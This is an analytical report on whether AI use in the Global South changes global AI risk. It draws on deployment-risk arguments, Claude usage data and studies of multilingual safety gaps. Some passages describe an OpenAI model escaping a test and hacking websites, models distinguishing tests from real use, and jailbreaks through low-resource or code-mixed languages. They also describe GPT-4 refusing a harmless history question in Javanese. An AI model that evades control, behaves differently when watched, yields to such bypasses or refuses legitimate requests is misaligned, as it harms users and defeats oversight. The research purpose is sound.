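# Does AI use outside the countries that build frontier models shape global AI risk?

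## The question and its terms

Most research on severe AI risk concerns a small number of systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and companies in the United States and China train almost all of them. Analysts who worry about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to many societies at once, have mostly studied what these models can do, how well their developers restrain them and what testers find before release. Critics, many of them African and Asian researchers, answer that this leaves out dangers that arise where people use AI, above all in the Global South: the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. (China develops frontier models, so it needs separate treatment.)

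The disagreement is partly about whose suffering counts and partly about what causes the risk. If risk depends almost wholly on what a model can do, whether people use it in Lagos or Los Angeles makes little difference to the rest of the world, and a good laboratory test covers both. If risk also depends on local courts, clinics, languages and police forces, a test in California or London can miss part of the danger, and some of what it misses may harm people far from the country of use.

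### Starting from the frontier

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, the main official survey of the frontier-centred approach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition and limited it to what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capability. They list scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use. Malfunctions range from invented facts to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are the effects of wide adoption on jobs and on people's capacity to choose for themselves. They also review remedies, including tests for dangerous capabilities before release and safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop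 a model from giving harmful help or answers.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues say they dropped those subjects because the "evidence dilemma" is sharpest at the frontier, where scientists know least, and because other bodies, including a UN scientific panel, can take on the broader social questions. The dilemma is that policymakers must choose between acting early, which may entrench useless or harmful rules, and waiting for proof, which may leave people unprotected. Several governments in the Global South (Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil and Chile) nominated members of the expert panel, though the panel gave only technical feedback.

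There is a good case for starting with capability, as Bengio and colleagues do, because the worst possible outcome becomes more severe as models become more capable. A model that cannot help anybody make a pathogen will not contribute to a pandemic, however carelessly a ministry or a hospital uses it. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Loss of control has since become a less remote worry. In *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, Chandran (2026) writes that OpenAI's models broke free during a test and hacked other websites, and that the company paused training on a model some weeks later.

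A regulator can also deal with the few firms that develop leading AI systems, but nobody can inspect every bank, clinic and welfare office that uses their products. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most firms can't afford. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

Bengio and colleagues concede that the practical argument has gaps. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters people can run and alter outside the developer's control. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test before release is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it once was. They also warn in their introduction that risks may take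 different forms in different countries, because adoption, infrastructure and institutions vary. The critics' case mostly expands on that warning.

### Orembo's argument

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives a short version of it. Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She wrote in July 2026, after the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. By her account, the safety session there dealt with how to make national frameworks compatible and did not address what safety is.

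Orembo distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as assisting an attack or acting against instructions. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with the institutions and people that use it. She accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but holds that many of the harms Africans now face are deployment risks. She gives everyday examples: a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, automated welfare decisions that cannot be appealed, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested.

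She next argues that rules such as transparency reports, risk tiers and voluntary commitments depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, formal employment that leaves records, and a press strong enough to expose failures. For example, a developer might publish an admission that its model performs badly for some group of users. The admission leads to action only where institutions work well enough for a journalist to report it, a regulator to demand a fix or an injured person to sue.

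Orembo concludes that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm elsewhere, because the relationships around the unchanged model are different. In her account, this gap persists because a country that cannot test an imported system has to rely on evidence from somewhere else, which leaves deployment risk under-measured. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often get access to unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with developers, but Kenya is one of very few countries in the Global South that belong to their network. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union because she thinks it unlikely that each of the fifty-four African countries could build its own.

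The conclusion is hard to dispute, since a test result holds for the conditions of the test. But deployment risk, as Orembo uses the term, covers very different problems. If a welfare decision cannot be appealed, that is the welfare office's fault, and model testing would not reveal it. The translation failure is a fault of the model that a tester who knew the language could find. Testing in more languages at the existing institutes would therefore reduce only part of the problem. Orembo also calls deployment harms "existential" because of their slow violence. The word may be apt for a family that loses access to credit or gets the wrong medicine, but it has a different meaning in the literature on human extinction, and none of her examples alone comes near catastrophic risk.

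Orembo gives no figures either. Popken and Raman (2026) offer some support for the mechanism in *Building LLMs?*. They interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in law, education and journalism. With some exceptions, practitioners in the Global South gave the models more complex and valuable tasks, while those in richer countries were more cautious. Where institutions were already stretched, the models had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists. Popken and Raman conclude that this increases the benefits but also makes harm more likely and more severe. Orembo's account would predict this, since people rely more heavily on the same model with less institutional support. The interviews cannot establish a rate of harm, though, and interviewees in South America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East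 mostly described good effects. In a town without a lawyer, it may be fairer to compare a chatbot's legal advice with no advice than with a lawyer's.

### The Brookings series

Much of this was in print before the Geneva meeting. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a series on AI safety from the perspective of the "Global Majority". Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, uses that term for Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Middle East, Oceania, and Central, South and Southeast Asia. She argues that the safety debate has focused too much on speculative existential risks and too little on harms that people already suffer.

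Okolo's most concrete evidence is that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, covers non-Western languages and knowledge poorly, and that two other standard tests, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, favour people and systems that know American law, politics and culture. She would add exams such as the West African Senior School Certificate Examination, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. These would measure whether a model is competent in Thailand, for example, but not whether it refuses a dangerous request in Thai, which is closer to what safety institutes test.

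The six contributors Okolo announced had different aims. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, writing on Southeast Asia, planned to recommend multilingual evaluations and closer ties to existing safety work. Ben Kereopa-Yorke planned to argue that current discourse in Oceania rests on colonial misconceptions, and to propose frameworks based on environmental justice and digital sovereignty. Grace Chege wrote about Africa's dependence on the producers of open-access models, and Maia Levy-Daniel and Craig Ramlal wrote about governance in Latin America and the Caribbean. The difference between Ee and Kraprayoon's approach and Kereopa-Yorke's matters for the rest of this report. Someone who extends evaluations to Thai or Swahili keeps the frontier account of risk and fills a gap in it, whereas someone who redefines safety wants a different account.

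In a later Brookings commentary, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) favour an extended definition of AI safety that covers catastrophic misuse, bias and labour market disruption. They argue that poorer countries should treat safety as a condition of lasting development, because shocks are likely to fall hardest on the states with the fewest resources to absorb them. If they are right, governments in the Global South have their own reasons to care about frontier models, and the choice between "future" and "present" risks is partly a false one.

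### What news coverage can show

If priorities differ between regions, press coverage might differ too. Two papers by the same three researchers are relevant here. For the preprint *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), they collected articles from 27 countries and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the harms in them. African outlets devoted a larger share of their coverage to societal risks, and a smaller share to existential risks, than outlets in any other region.

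That fits Orembo's account, but the result is fragile. The researchers used only English-language articles, 43% of them from US outlets, and included no Latin American country. The instructions to GPT-4o in the appendix also mistakenly define "existential threats" with the wording for unequal access. If GPT-4o used that definition, the figures for existential risk measure something else.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) later cut the sample to six countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa) and used a different list of risks, from a repository at MIT. The researchers searched a global news database for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Their filter left 178,172 links, but they could retrieve only 31,252 articles, mostly because of dead pages and paywalls. GPT-4o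 then classified 20,935 of these as describing an effect of AI. The model scored 0.82 at this step, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when checked against the researchers' own labels on a sample of 300.

Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them a much smaller share of coverage than American, British, South African and Australian outlets did. India and South Africa, the two Global South countries in the sample, fall on opposite sides, so the split does not follow the line between rich and poor countries. Within the US, the ranking also varied with outlets' politics. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm.

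News coverage of this sort is decent evidence of what editors think is worth printing and what voters and legislators hear about. It is sometimes the first record of a harm, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, draws heavily on newspaper articles. But it is poor evidence of how often a harm happens or how bad it could get. Newspapers run few stories about disasters that have not yet happened, and none about mistranslations in languages that no reporter covers. By Orembo's own argument, the places with the most deployment harm may also have the weakest press. We therefore cannot infer that frontier risks are small in Africa because they rank low in the news, or that deployment harms are rare there because the news does not mention them.

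### Four routes from local use to global risk

The remaining question is by what causal path, if any, AI use in one country could change global risk. The four labels below are for sorting cases and do not come from any published typology. A single incident can fall under more than one label.

*Exposure* means that AI harms people in the country where it is used, which adds to total harm worldwide. Orembo cites a machine translation that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error that could kill a patient without affecting anyone abroad.

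*Origin* means that misuse starts in one country and harms people in others. For example, a fraud ring can use a chatbot to write fluent messages to victims on another continent. Bengio and colleagues count scams among the well-documented misuses of AI, but note that systematic data on prevalence are scarce.

*Shared weakness* means that anyone can exploit a flaw left unfixed for neglected users. According to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), people in the Global South often use models "off the shelf" with safety filters that developers designed in English, so a person anywhere might get past a filter by translating a harmful request into a low-resource language. A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable text for training and testing, however many people speak it.

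*Response capacity* is the ability to detect, contain and repair an incident. Where it is weak, harm lasts longer or spreads. In 2022, a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica led to a national emergency. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost to the economy at about 2.4% of annual GDP, and they fear that AI will make such attacks more frequent and severe.

Each route requires different evidence. Exposure is the easiest to establish but gives the weakest support for a claim about catastrophe, because an error has to reach a great many people before it changes the world total much. A claim about origin requires knowing whether the attackers could have done the same damage without AI or from somewhere else. A shared weakness matters only while it remains unfixed, and only if exploiting it yields something dangerous. Response capacity changes the risk to other countries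 only when the incident can cross a border, as with malware or a pathogen but not a wrongful welfare decision.

### Neglect and global effect

Writers on this subject often conflate the claim that harms in the Global South are neglected with the claim that AI use there changes the risk for everyone. Either can be true without the other. If a lender's algorithm excludes market traders in Accra and no regulator notices, the harm is neglected but doesn't make people in Oslo less safe. A scam operation that robs pensioners in Ohio may have global effects and still receive the full attention of the police.

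Chandran's headline, with its "Failing Users Everywhere", can be read as being about harm to users or about danger to other people as well. So can the list of problems in Digital Trends' *AI has a safety problem nobody is ready for*, which draws on reporting by Rest of World, the outlet that published Chandran's analysis. A chatbot that misunderstands Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, hurts the person who relies on it, while a filter that is easier to bypass in such a language also endangers others if the model behind it can do serious damage.

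At the India AI summit in 2026, Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, rejected the idea of a "Global South problem". "It's everybody's problem," she said, because whatever developers build has to work for the entire world (Outlook Business, *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality*, 2026). This is a persuasive standard for good design, but it does not imply that a model's ignorance of caste in India endangers anyone in Brazil. Neglect is reason enough to act, so advocates can justify better translation or a right of appeal without showing a global effect, but they do need to show one if they want to argue that frontier-centred analysts have misjudged the size of global risk.

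Only two countries are frontier developers, so "outside the frontier-developer countries" covers far more than the Global South, including Australia, Japan and most of Europe. Okolo draws the same distinction within Oceania, separating Australia and New Zealand, which have national AI strategies, from the small island states. Arguments about weak courts or absent regulators don't apply to Australia, but arguments about weaknesses shared across countries may, because a person in Sydney can type a request in a poorly guarded language as easily as anyone else.

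## Who uses AI where, and for what

All four routes start with somebody using an AI system, so it matters how much people in each country use AI and what they use it for. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbot. Since 2025 it has published an "Economic Index" based on its users' conversations. The third edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), was the first to break the figures down by country.

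### From a million conversations to an index

Appel and colleagues drew a random sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, from between 4 and 11 August 2025. They left out conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible violations of its safety rules. They located the rest by IP address and dropped those that came through VPNs and similar services, which hide a user's location. Because they counted conversations rather than people, one person can appear many times.

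Claude then sorts the conversations so that researchers do not have to read them. It matches each one to a task in O*NET, a US government list of what workers in each occupation do. It also labels how the user and the model divide the work. In "automation", the user hands over a task, either with almost no back-and-forth or by reporting results until the output works. In "augmentation", the user asks for explanations, develops a draft with the model or asks for feedback. To protect privacy, Anthropic suppresses figures based on fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

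A country's usage index is its share of Claude conversations divided by its share of the population aged 15 to 64. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

India had 7.2% of all Claude conversations, more than any country except the United States, but its index was only 0.27 because its working-age population is so large. The United States had an index of 3.62, so the average working-age American used Claude about thirteen times as much as the average working-age Indian. Israel had the highest index, at 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.57. Indonesia had 0.36 and Nigeria 0.2.

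If 7.2 divided by India's population share gives 0.27, that share must be about 27%. India has less than a fifth of the world's working-age people, so the calculation must leave out a large part of the world. Appel and colleagues do not list the missing countries, though their map marks some places where Claude is unavailable. China is almost certainly the largest of them, because Anthropic does not operate there (Fan and Nguyen 2026, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper). If the calculation included every country, India's index would be nearer 0.4. The ranking would stay the same, since every country's index would rise by the same proportion. But a value of 1 is roughly the average for the places Anthropic serves, not for the world.

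India's position has hardly moved since. *Anthropic reveals where India's AI users are* (Financial Express) ranked it 101st of 116 countries on data from November 2025. *India ranks low on Claude usage* (Business Today) ranked it 98th, with an index of 0.28, on data from February 2026.

Income predicts most of the variation between countries. In the August 2025 data, a country with 1% higher GDP per working-age person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. Appel and colleagues suggest several reasons, including better internet connections and a larger share of office jobs, but they did not test them against one another. The gap does not appear to be closing. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with data from February 2026 and found that the top twenty countries' share of use, adjusted for population, had risen from 45% to 48% in three months.

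### Code, coursework and legal documents

More than half of Claude use in India in August 2025 was for coding, against roughly a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues present this as part of a general pattern in which low-use countries concentrate on programming and high-use countries branch out, but their data barely support it. Across countries, the usage index explains less than 1% of the variation in the share of computing tasks, and the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.385). India's large software services industry is probably a better explanation. Four areas with established technology hubs (Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi) accounted for over half of the country's Claude use in November 2025.

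The relationship between income and coursework is clearer. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) divided Claude conversations from November 2025 into work (46%), personal use (35%) and coursework (19%). Coursework had its largest share in the poorest countries, and personal use had its largest share in the richest. Indonesia had the highest coursework share of all. Anthropic adds that Microsoft researchers found a similar pattern, with school use more common at lower incomes and leisure use more common at higher ones, so the result is less likely to be specific to Claude's customers. One plausible explanation is that students can do a lot with the free version, while long software projects need a paid account.

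However, the coursework figures depend partly on the time of year. By February 2026 the worldwide share had fallen to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday and partly because new, more casual users had joined. Each edition covers a single week, which may fall during exams in one country and vacation in another.

People's exposure to AI risk may depend more on what they ask about than on how often they ask. Brazilian users asked for legal help and document drafting at five times the worldwide rate, and for translation and language learning at more than six times. Appel and colleagues connect the legal requests with the early adoption of AI in Brazil's courts. In interviews with Popken and Raman, practitioners in the Global South also described giving models higher-stakes tasks. A mistake in a court filing can lead to someone losing their home, which is much more serious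 than the afternoon usually lost to a mistake in a website's layout.

Caution in using AI does not always rise with a country's wealth. Appel and colleagues list the most over-represented requests for the United States, Brazil, Vietnam and India. Medical guidance appears only on the American list, at 1.29 times the worldwide rate, and the Indian list consists entirely of software work.

### Handing over the whole task

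The finding most relevant to Orembo's argument is that people in low-use countries, most of which are poor, were more likely to hand Claude a complete task. Some tasks suit delegation better than others, so Appel and colleagues separated users' habits from the mix of tasks they brought. They calculated what each country's automation share would be if its users delegated every kind of task at the worldwide rate, then tested whether the usage index predicted the variation this left unexplained.

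It did. For each additional point on the index, the automation share was about 3.1 percentage points lower, and the relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation. On that slope, a country with Nigeria's index would have an automation share about 11 points higher than a country with the American index and the same mix of tasks. (Anthropic's own web summary gives a different figure, a reduction of roughly 3% for every 1% increase in use. That would be a far steeper relationship and does not match the chart in the full report.)

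The eleven-point difference is real, but it doesn't mean that one group supervises AI while the other obeys it. In the November data, Claude rated how much decision-making users left to it on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.60 in India and 3.38 worldwide. Most Indian use still counted as augmentation, according to CIOL's *Indian AI Users See 15x Productivity Gains, Ranks Second Globally in Usage*. The type of product seems to matter at least as much as the country. Anthropic (2026), in an edition published in June, compared blog posts and articles written in ordinary Claude chats and in Claude Code, its tool for longer independent work. The median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

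Nobody has a good explanation for the country difference. Appel and colleagues speculated that early adopters everywhere might delegate more, and that low-use countries have mostly early adopters. But in the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to delegate than newer users. So if early adopters dominate in poorer countries, as Anthropic still believes, users there should delegate less. The longer-standing users were also about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or about four after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model, the country and other factors.

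Delegation could make errors harder to notice, because the user has fewer rounds of conversation in which to spot them. A nurse who pastes in a drug leaflet, asks for a translation and copies out the answer has one chance to catch a mistake, and none if she can't read the target language. Orembo cites an error of this kind, a mistranslation of "antibiotics". Anthropic uses translation as its example of a task with high automation (the user gives little input) and low autonomy (the model makes few decisions).

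None of this shows that users in low-use countries suffer more harm. The records end with the conversation, so they don't show whether somebody tested the code before installing it or whether a colleague corrected the leaflet. Claude also judges its own success, so a fluent mistranslation may well count as a success. By that measure, countries whose users wrote more sophisticated prompts actually had lower success rates. Anthropic thinks this may be because people there attempt harder tasks.

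Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, in the June edition, slightly supports the idea that people in poorer countries rely on the model more. Respondents there gave estimates about ten percentage points higher than those in rich countries for the share of their work that AI could do entirely on its own. But the sample was unusual, since only 12% of respondents were women and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs.

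### The IMF's concentration index

Fan and Nguyen used the same records to study whose work AI speeds up within each country. They sorted the conversations into nine broad occupational groups and weighted them by Claude's estimate of the time saved on each task. They then ranked the groups by pay in each country and checked whether the time savings were concentrated in the better-paid groups.

The formula is short. For each occupational group, let *g* be its share of the hours saved, *e* its share of employment and *R* its position in the country's wage ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The concentration index is then

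(2/μ) × the sum over all groups of *g* × (*R* − ½) × *e*,

where μ is the sum of *g* × *e*. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that the savings tilt towards better-paid work. In Fan and Nguyen's worked example, a country has three occupations with a third of the workforce each. The worst-paid gets 10% of the hours saved, the middle one 20% and the best-paid 70%, which gives an index of 0.4.

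In the February 2026 data, the index was 0.49 for the United States, 0.78 for Kenya, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. A value near 1 means that almost all the estimated time savings fall in a few well-paid occupations that employ very few people. Fan and Nguyen conclude that in most low-income countries AI remains confined to a small group of professionals. But they also found that the index fell in the most recent period in 43 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods they compared.

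The index is a weaker guide to differences in use than it looks, because it also depends on how many professionals a country has. Professionals had 84% of the estimated time savings in the United States too, but they make up 23% of American workers and managers rank above them in pay. The American index would therefore reach only about 0.53 even if professionals had all of the savings. In Tanzania, professionals are fewer than 5% of workers, so the same degree of concentration produces a value close to 1. Much of the gap between 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania comes from differences between the two labour markets, and would exist even if Claude's users in both countries did the same things.

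Fan and Nguyen also infer occupations from tasks, not from users' actual jobs. Helping students with coursework is a task in the education group, so a student in Kampala who asks for help with an essay may be counted as a teacher saving time. This matters most in the poorest countries, where coursework is most common.

The privacy rules may add to the distortion. Claude failed to classify only 2.7% of conversations worldwide, but when Anthropic broke the data down by country, 29% had no task assigned, mostly because the counts fell below the privacy threshold. In a country with few users, the threshold removes rare tasks and leaves common ones, such as fixing software. For 20 of the 81 countries, all the classified conversations fell into a single occupational group, which may reflect the size of the sample as much as the country.

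Fan and Nguyen also valued the time saved at $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, with 96% going to high-income countries. The gains equaled 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The total depends on a guess about Claude's market share, and ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions. The split between rich and poor countries also reflects the choice to value each hour at local wages. That is reasonable in a study of economic gains, but the 96% does not measure rich countries' share of the exposure to AI's errors, because the harm from an error such as a wrong drug dose does not depend on local wages.

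### What the records leave out

These data cover only one company's users, which is their most obvious limit. Fan and Nguyen cite web-traffic data that put Claude at 3 to 4% of visits to AI chatbots. Its share among professionals is larger, and its users have historically included more software engineers than its competitors' users. So the high share of coding in India may partly reflect which Indians choose Claude over ChatGPT or Gemini. *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (The Indian Express, 2026) also warns that Claude use may not reflect overall AI adoption in the country.

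The country figures also cover only direct conversations with Claude. Anthropic also sells access through an API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own products, but it has not published where that traffic comes from. If a Kenyan company put a Claude-based homework helper inside a messaging app, the pupils using it would not appear in Kenya's total. Use of open-weight models is even harder to count, because a developer such as China's DeepSeek has no record of what people do with copies on their own machines. If people in poorer countries get much of their AI in these ways, the usage index understates how much they rely on it.

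Locating users by IP address also introduces errors. People in countries where Claude is unavailable have to disguise their location to use it. Anthropic excludes their conversations from its data when it detects this, and otherwise assigns them to the wrong country. In small countries, a little unusual traffic can outweigh ordinary use. Anthropic removed the Seychelles from its November 2025 country analysis because much of the use it saw there was abusive.

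Language may also affect the records. Fan and Nguyen found that their concentration index fell faster in countries where English is an official language. They suspect that AI models learn more about a country's laws, school curricula and business paperwork when these are in English, which makes the models useful to more kinds of workers. The effect is very small, about 0.004 every three months on an index that runs from −1 to 1, and the statistical model that includes it explains only 14% of the variation. But if they are right, low use in a French- or Arabic-speaking country is partly a sign that the product works less well there.

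Anthropic's country figures describe ordinary use and are close to useless for showing where misuse comes from. Anthropic excludes conversations it has flagged as violations, so the data will leave out any fraud operation its systems catch, and an undetected one will look like business correspondence.

### The share outside the frontier-developer countries

In August 2025 the United States had 21.6% of Claude conversations, and China is not in the data, so roughly three-quarters of the use was outside the countries that build frontier models. Other rich countries had a good part of that, with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia together at about 19%. Thirteen countries of the Global South were among the thirty largest users: India, Brazil, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Pakistan, Mexico, the Philippines, Colombia, Nigeria, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa. Together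 they had about 21%, almost the same share as the United States, though their combined population is many times larger.

These proportions do not apply to AI as a whole. Counting Chinese people's use of Chinese models would raise the share of use in countries that build frontier models, perhaps by a lot, while counting downloaded models and messaging apps could raise or lower it. It is safer to conclude that use outside the two countries is too large to dismiss as marginal, and that use per person remains low in most of the Global South, at least for Claude. Low use limits exposure for now, because a chatbot's errors cannot reach many people if few consult it.

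Indian programming is a partial exception because its products are used abroad. India is the world's largest exporter of IT services, and Indians use Claude mostly for software work. If a programmer in Bengaluru has Claude write code and overlooks a flaw in it, the flaw may end up in a Frankfurt bank's systems. It could then cause harm outside India without anyone misusing Claude. The usage records cannot show how often this happens, or whether code written with Claude has more flaws than code written without it. Clients abroad may also test the code more thoroughly than the programmer did.

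## Safeguards in languages with little training data

In a language with little training data, a chatbot may comply with a harmful request that it would refuse in English, or it may misunderstand a harmless one. Records of how often people use the chatbot don't measure either failure. A misunderstanding mostly hurts the person who asked, while anyone with a translation tool can exploit the chatbot's compliance. Researchers often report both failures as one "safety gap", which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap could matter outside the country of use.

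### Why English safeguards carry over badly

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned from a huge body of text. People write or rank example answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Many developers also run guard models, which are separate filters that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Every stage needs labelled examples, most of which are in English.

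*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, collects figures showing that the gap between languages appears mostly after safety training. Before that training, Meta's LLaMA-2 produced harmful output at similar rates in languages with a lot of data (77.4%) and languages with little (80.4%). Afterward, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the training reduced harmful output in both groups, but by nearly twice as many percentage points in the languages with more data. Reward models picked the better answer 63–66% of the time in languages with a lot of data and 49–50% of the time, about chance, in those with little.

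Lucas and colleagues conclude that later adjustments can't fix the problem and that developers should build safety in during the first stage of training. Their best evidence for this remedy is a 78–89% fall in harmful answers from Aya 101, a multilingual model by the company Cohere. But *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Cohere itself, reports that fall as the difference between Aya before and after a fairly simple extra step, in which the model learned from a teacher model's safe answers to harmful prompts. If that is right, later training can work in many languages once somebody supplies the examples, and the shortage of examples is the main obstacle.

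Easily available text covers about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages, and little of it is good enough for training, according to Peppin and colleagues. Speakers can write new examples, but Cohere's Burmese group, which began with 35 keen volunteers, stopped contributing when civil war broke out. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in a commentary for the think tank CEPA that competition pushes investment towards a few dominant languages and that governments will have to pay for the rest.

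Safety research also concentrates on English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues searched papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". They labelled nearly 300 by hand for topic and language, and excluded 28% as irrelevant. Among the remaining papers, six from 2020 covered only English and one covered at least one other language. In 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered at least one other language. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language, and half the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

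Yong and colleagues call this a widening gap, and in absolute terms it grew from 5 papers to 83. But the share of papers covering another language also rose, from one of seven papers to nearly a quarter. The trend is weak evidence because the starting share is based on so few papers. Most of these papers tested many languages at once and none in depth. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about thirty languages. Lucas and colleagues, who reviewed 207 studies from a wider set of sources, found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They searched only for publications in English, so they could have missed work published in the languages concerned.

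Yong and colleagues reviewed developers' published reports on 24 highly ranked models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing.

Researchers often make up for missing tests by translating English ones, but translation introduces errors. MultiJail, a standard test set, contains 315 supposedly harmful requests in English and nine other languages. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked native speakers to check 945 of its translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had notable or serious faults. One translation turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up. The test may then count a model as failing for answering a harmless request. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate the 315 English originals,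 and it rated 45 of them as mostly harmless.

Translated tests also miss how people mix languages within a sentence, as Indians often do with Hindi and English. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* summarises four studies by its own research group, including one on this mixing. Harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and 69% of the time in mixed language, with rates above 90% in some Hindi and Arabic cases. The researchers traced the failures to the model's attention shifting from the words that signal danger to harmless parts of the sentence. Correcting for this recovered about 80% of the lost safety.

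In another of the four studies, the group corrected facts in a model in English, but the corrections often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. They infer that a safety fix made in English may also work only in English. This is plausible, but the experiment changed only facts and did not test refusals.

Some harmful content has no English original to translate. Yong and colleagues note that in Southeast Asia, "banana" can be an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values. A filter trained on English examples would not have learned to block this insult, or a fake message that copies the exact wording of a local mobile-money service. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* reports tests of small and medium-sized models on questions about eleven cultures. Models that looked safe on standard toxicity scores still gave answers that local annotators found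 insulting or harmful.

### Misunderstanding an innocent request

The clearest examples of the second failure come from medicine. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025) examines a public translation system's work in Amharic and Tigrinya, using texts from existing medical datasets. Errors were most common where the source contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figurative language, or where the source and target languages order words differently. Neither rephrasing the source sentence first nor translating it through a related language reduced the clinical risk when the underlying system was poor.

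Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, ran a small test with the hospital's interpreters. Google Translate and ChatGPT translated English phrases into other languages, and the interpreters translated the results back without seeing the originals. In Tigrinya, Amharic and Somali, both systems had produced nonsense and invented words. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, so better refusal training would not have helped. The patients at risk were in the United States. People who speak a language that AI handles badly face this risk wherever they live, although far more Tigrinya speakers live in Eritrea and Ethiopia than in Seattle.

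A model can produce more harmful output and follow fewer ordinary instructions in the same language, which Lucas and colleagues call a "dual curse". They rely on a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023. Harmful output rose from 1% in English to about 35% in languages with little training data, including 34% in Javanese, 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo. GPT-4 followed nearly all ordinary instructions in English, but only about 80% in these languages. According to Lucas and colleagues, it wrote ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refused to write in English, yet declined to help a Javanese-speaking student who asked about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, while giving an English speaker a proper answer to the same question.

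These numbers should be cited with the study's date. Lucas and colleagues first attribute the Javanese slurs to GPT-5, but the study they cite predates it, and they later attribute the same behaviour to GPT-4. They also say that the main figures come mostly from this one study and need independent replication.

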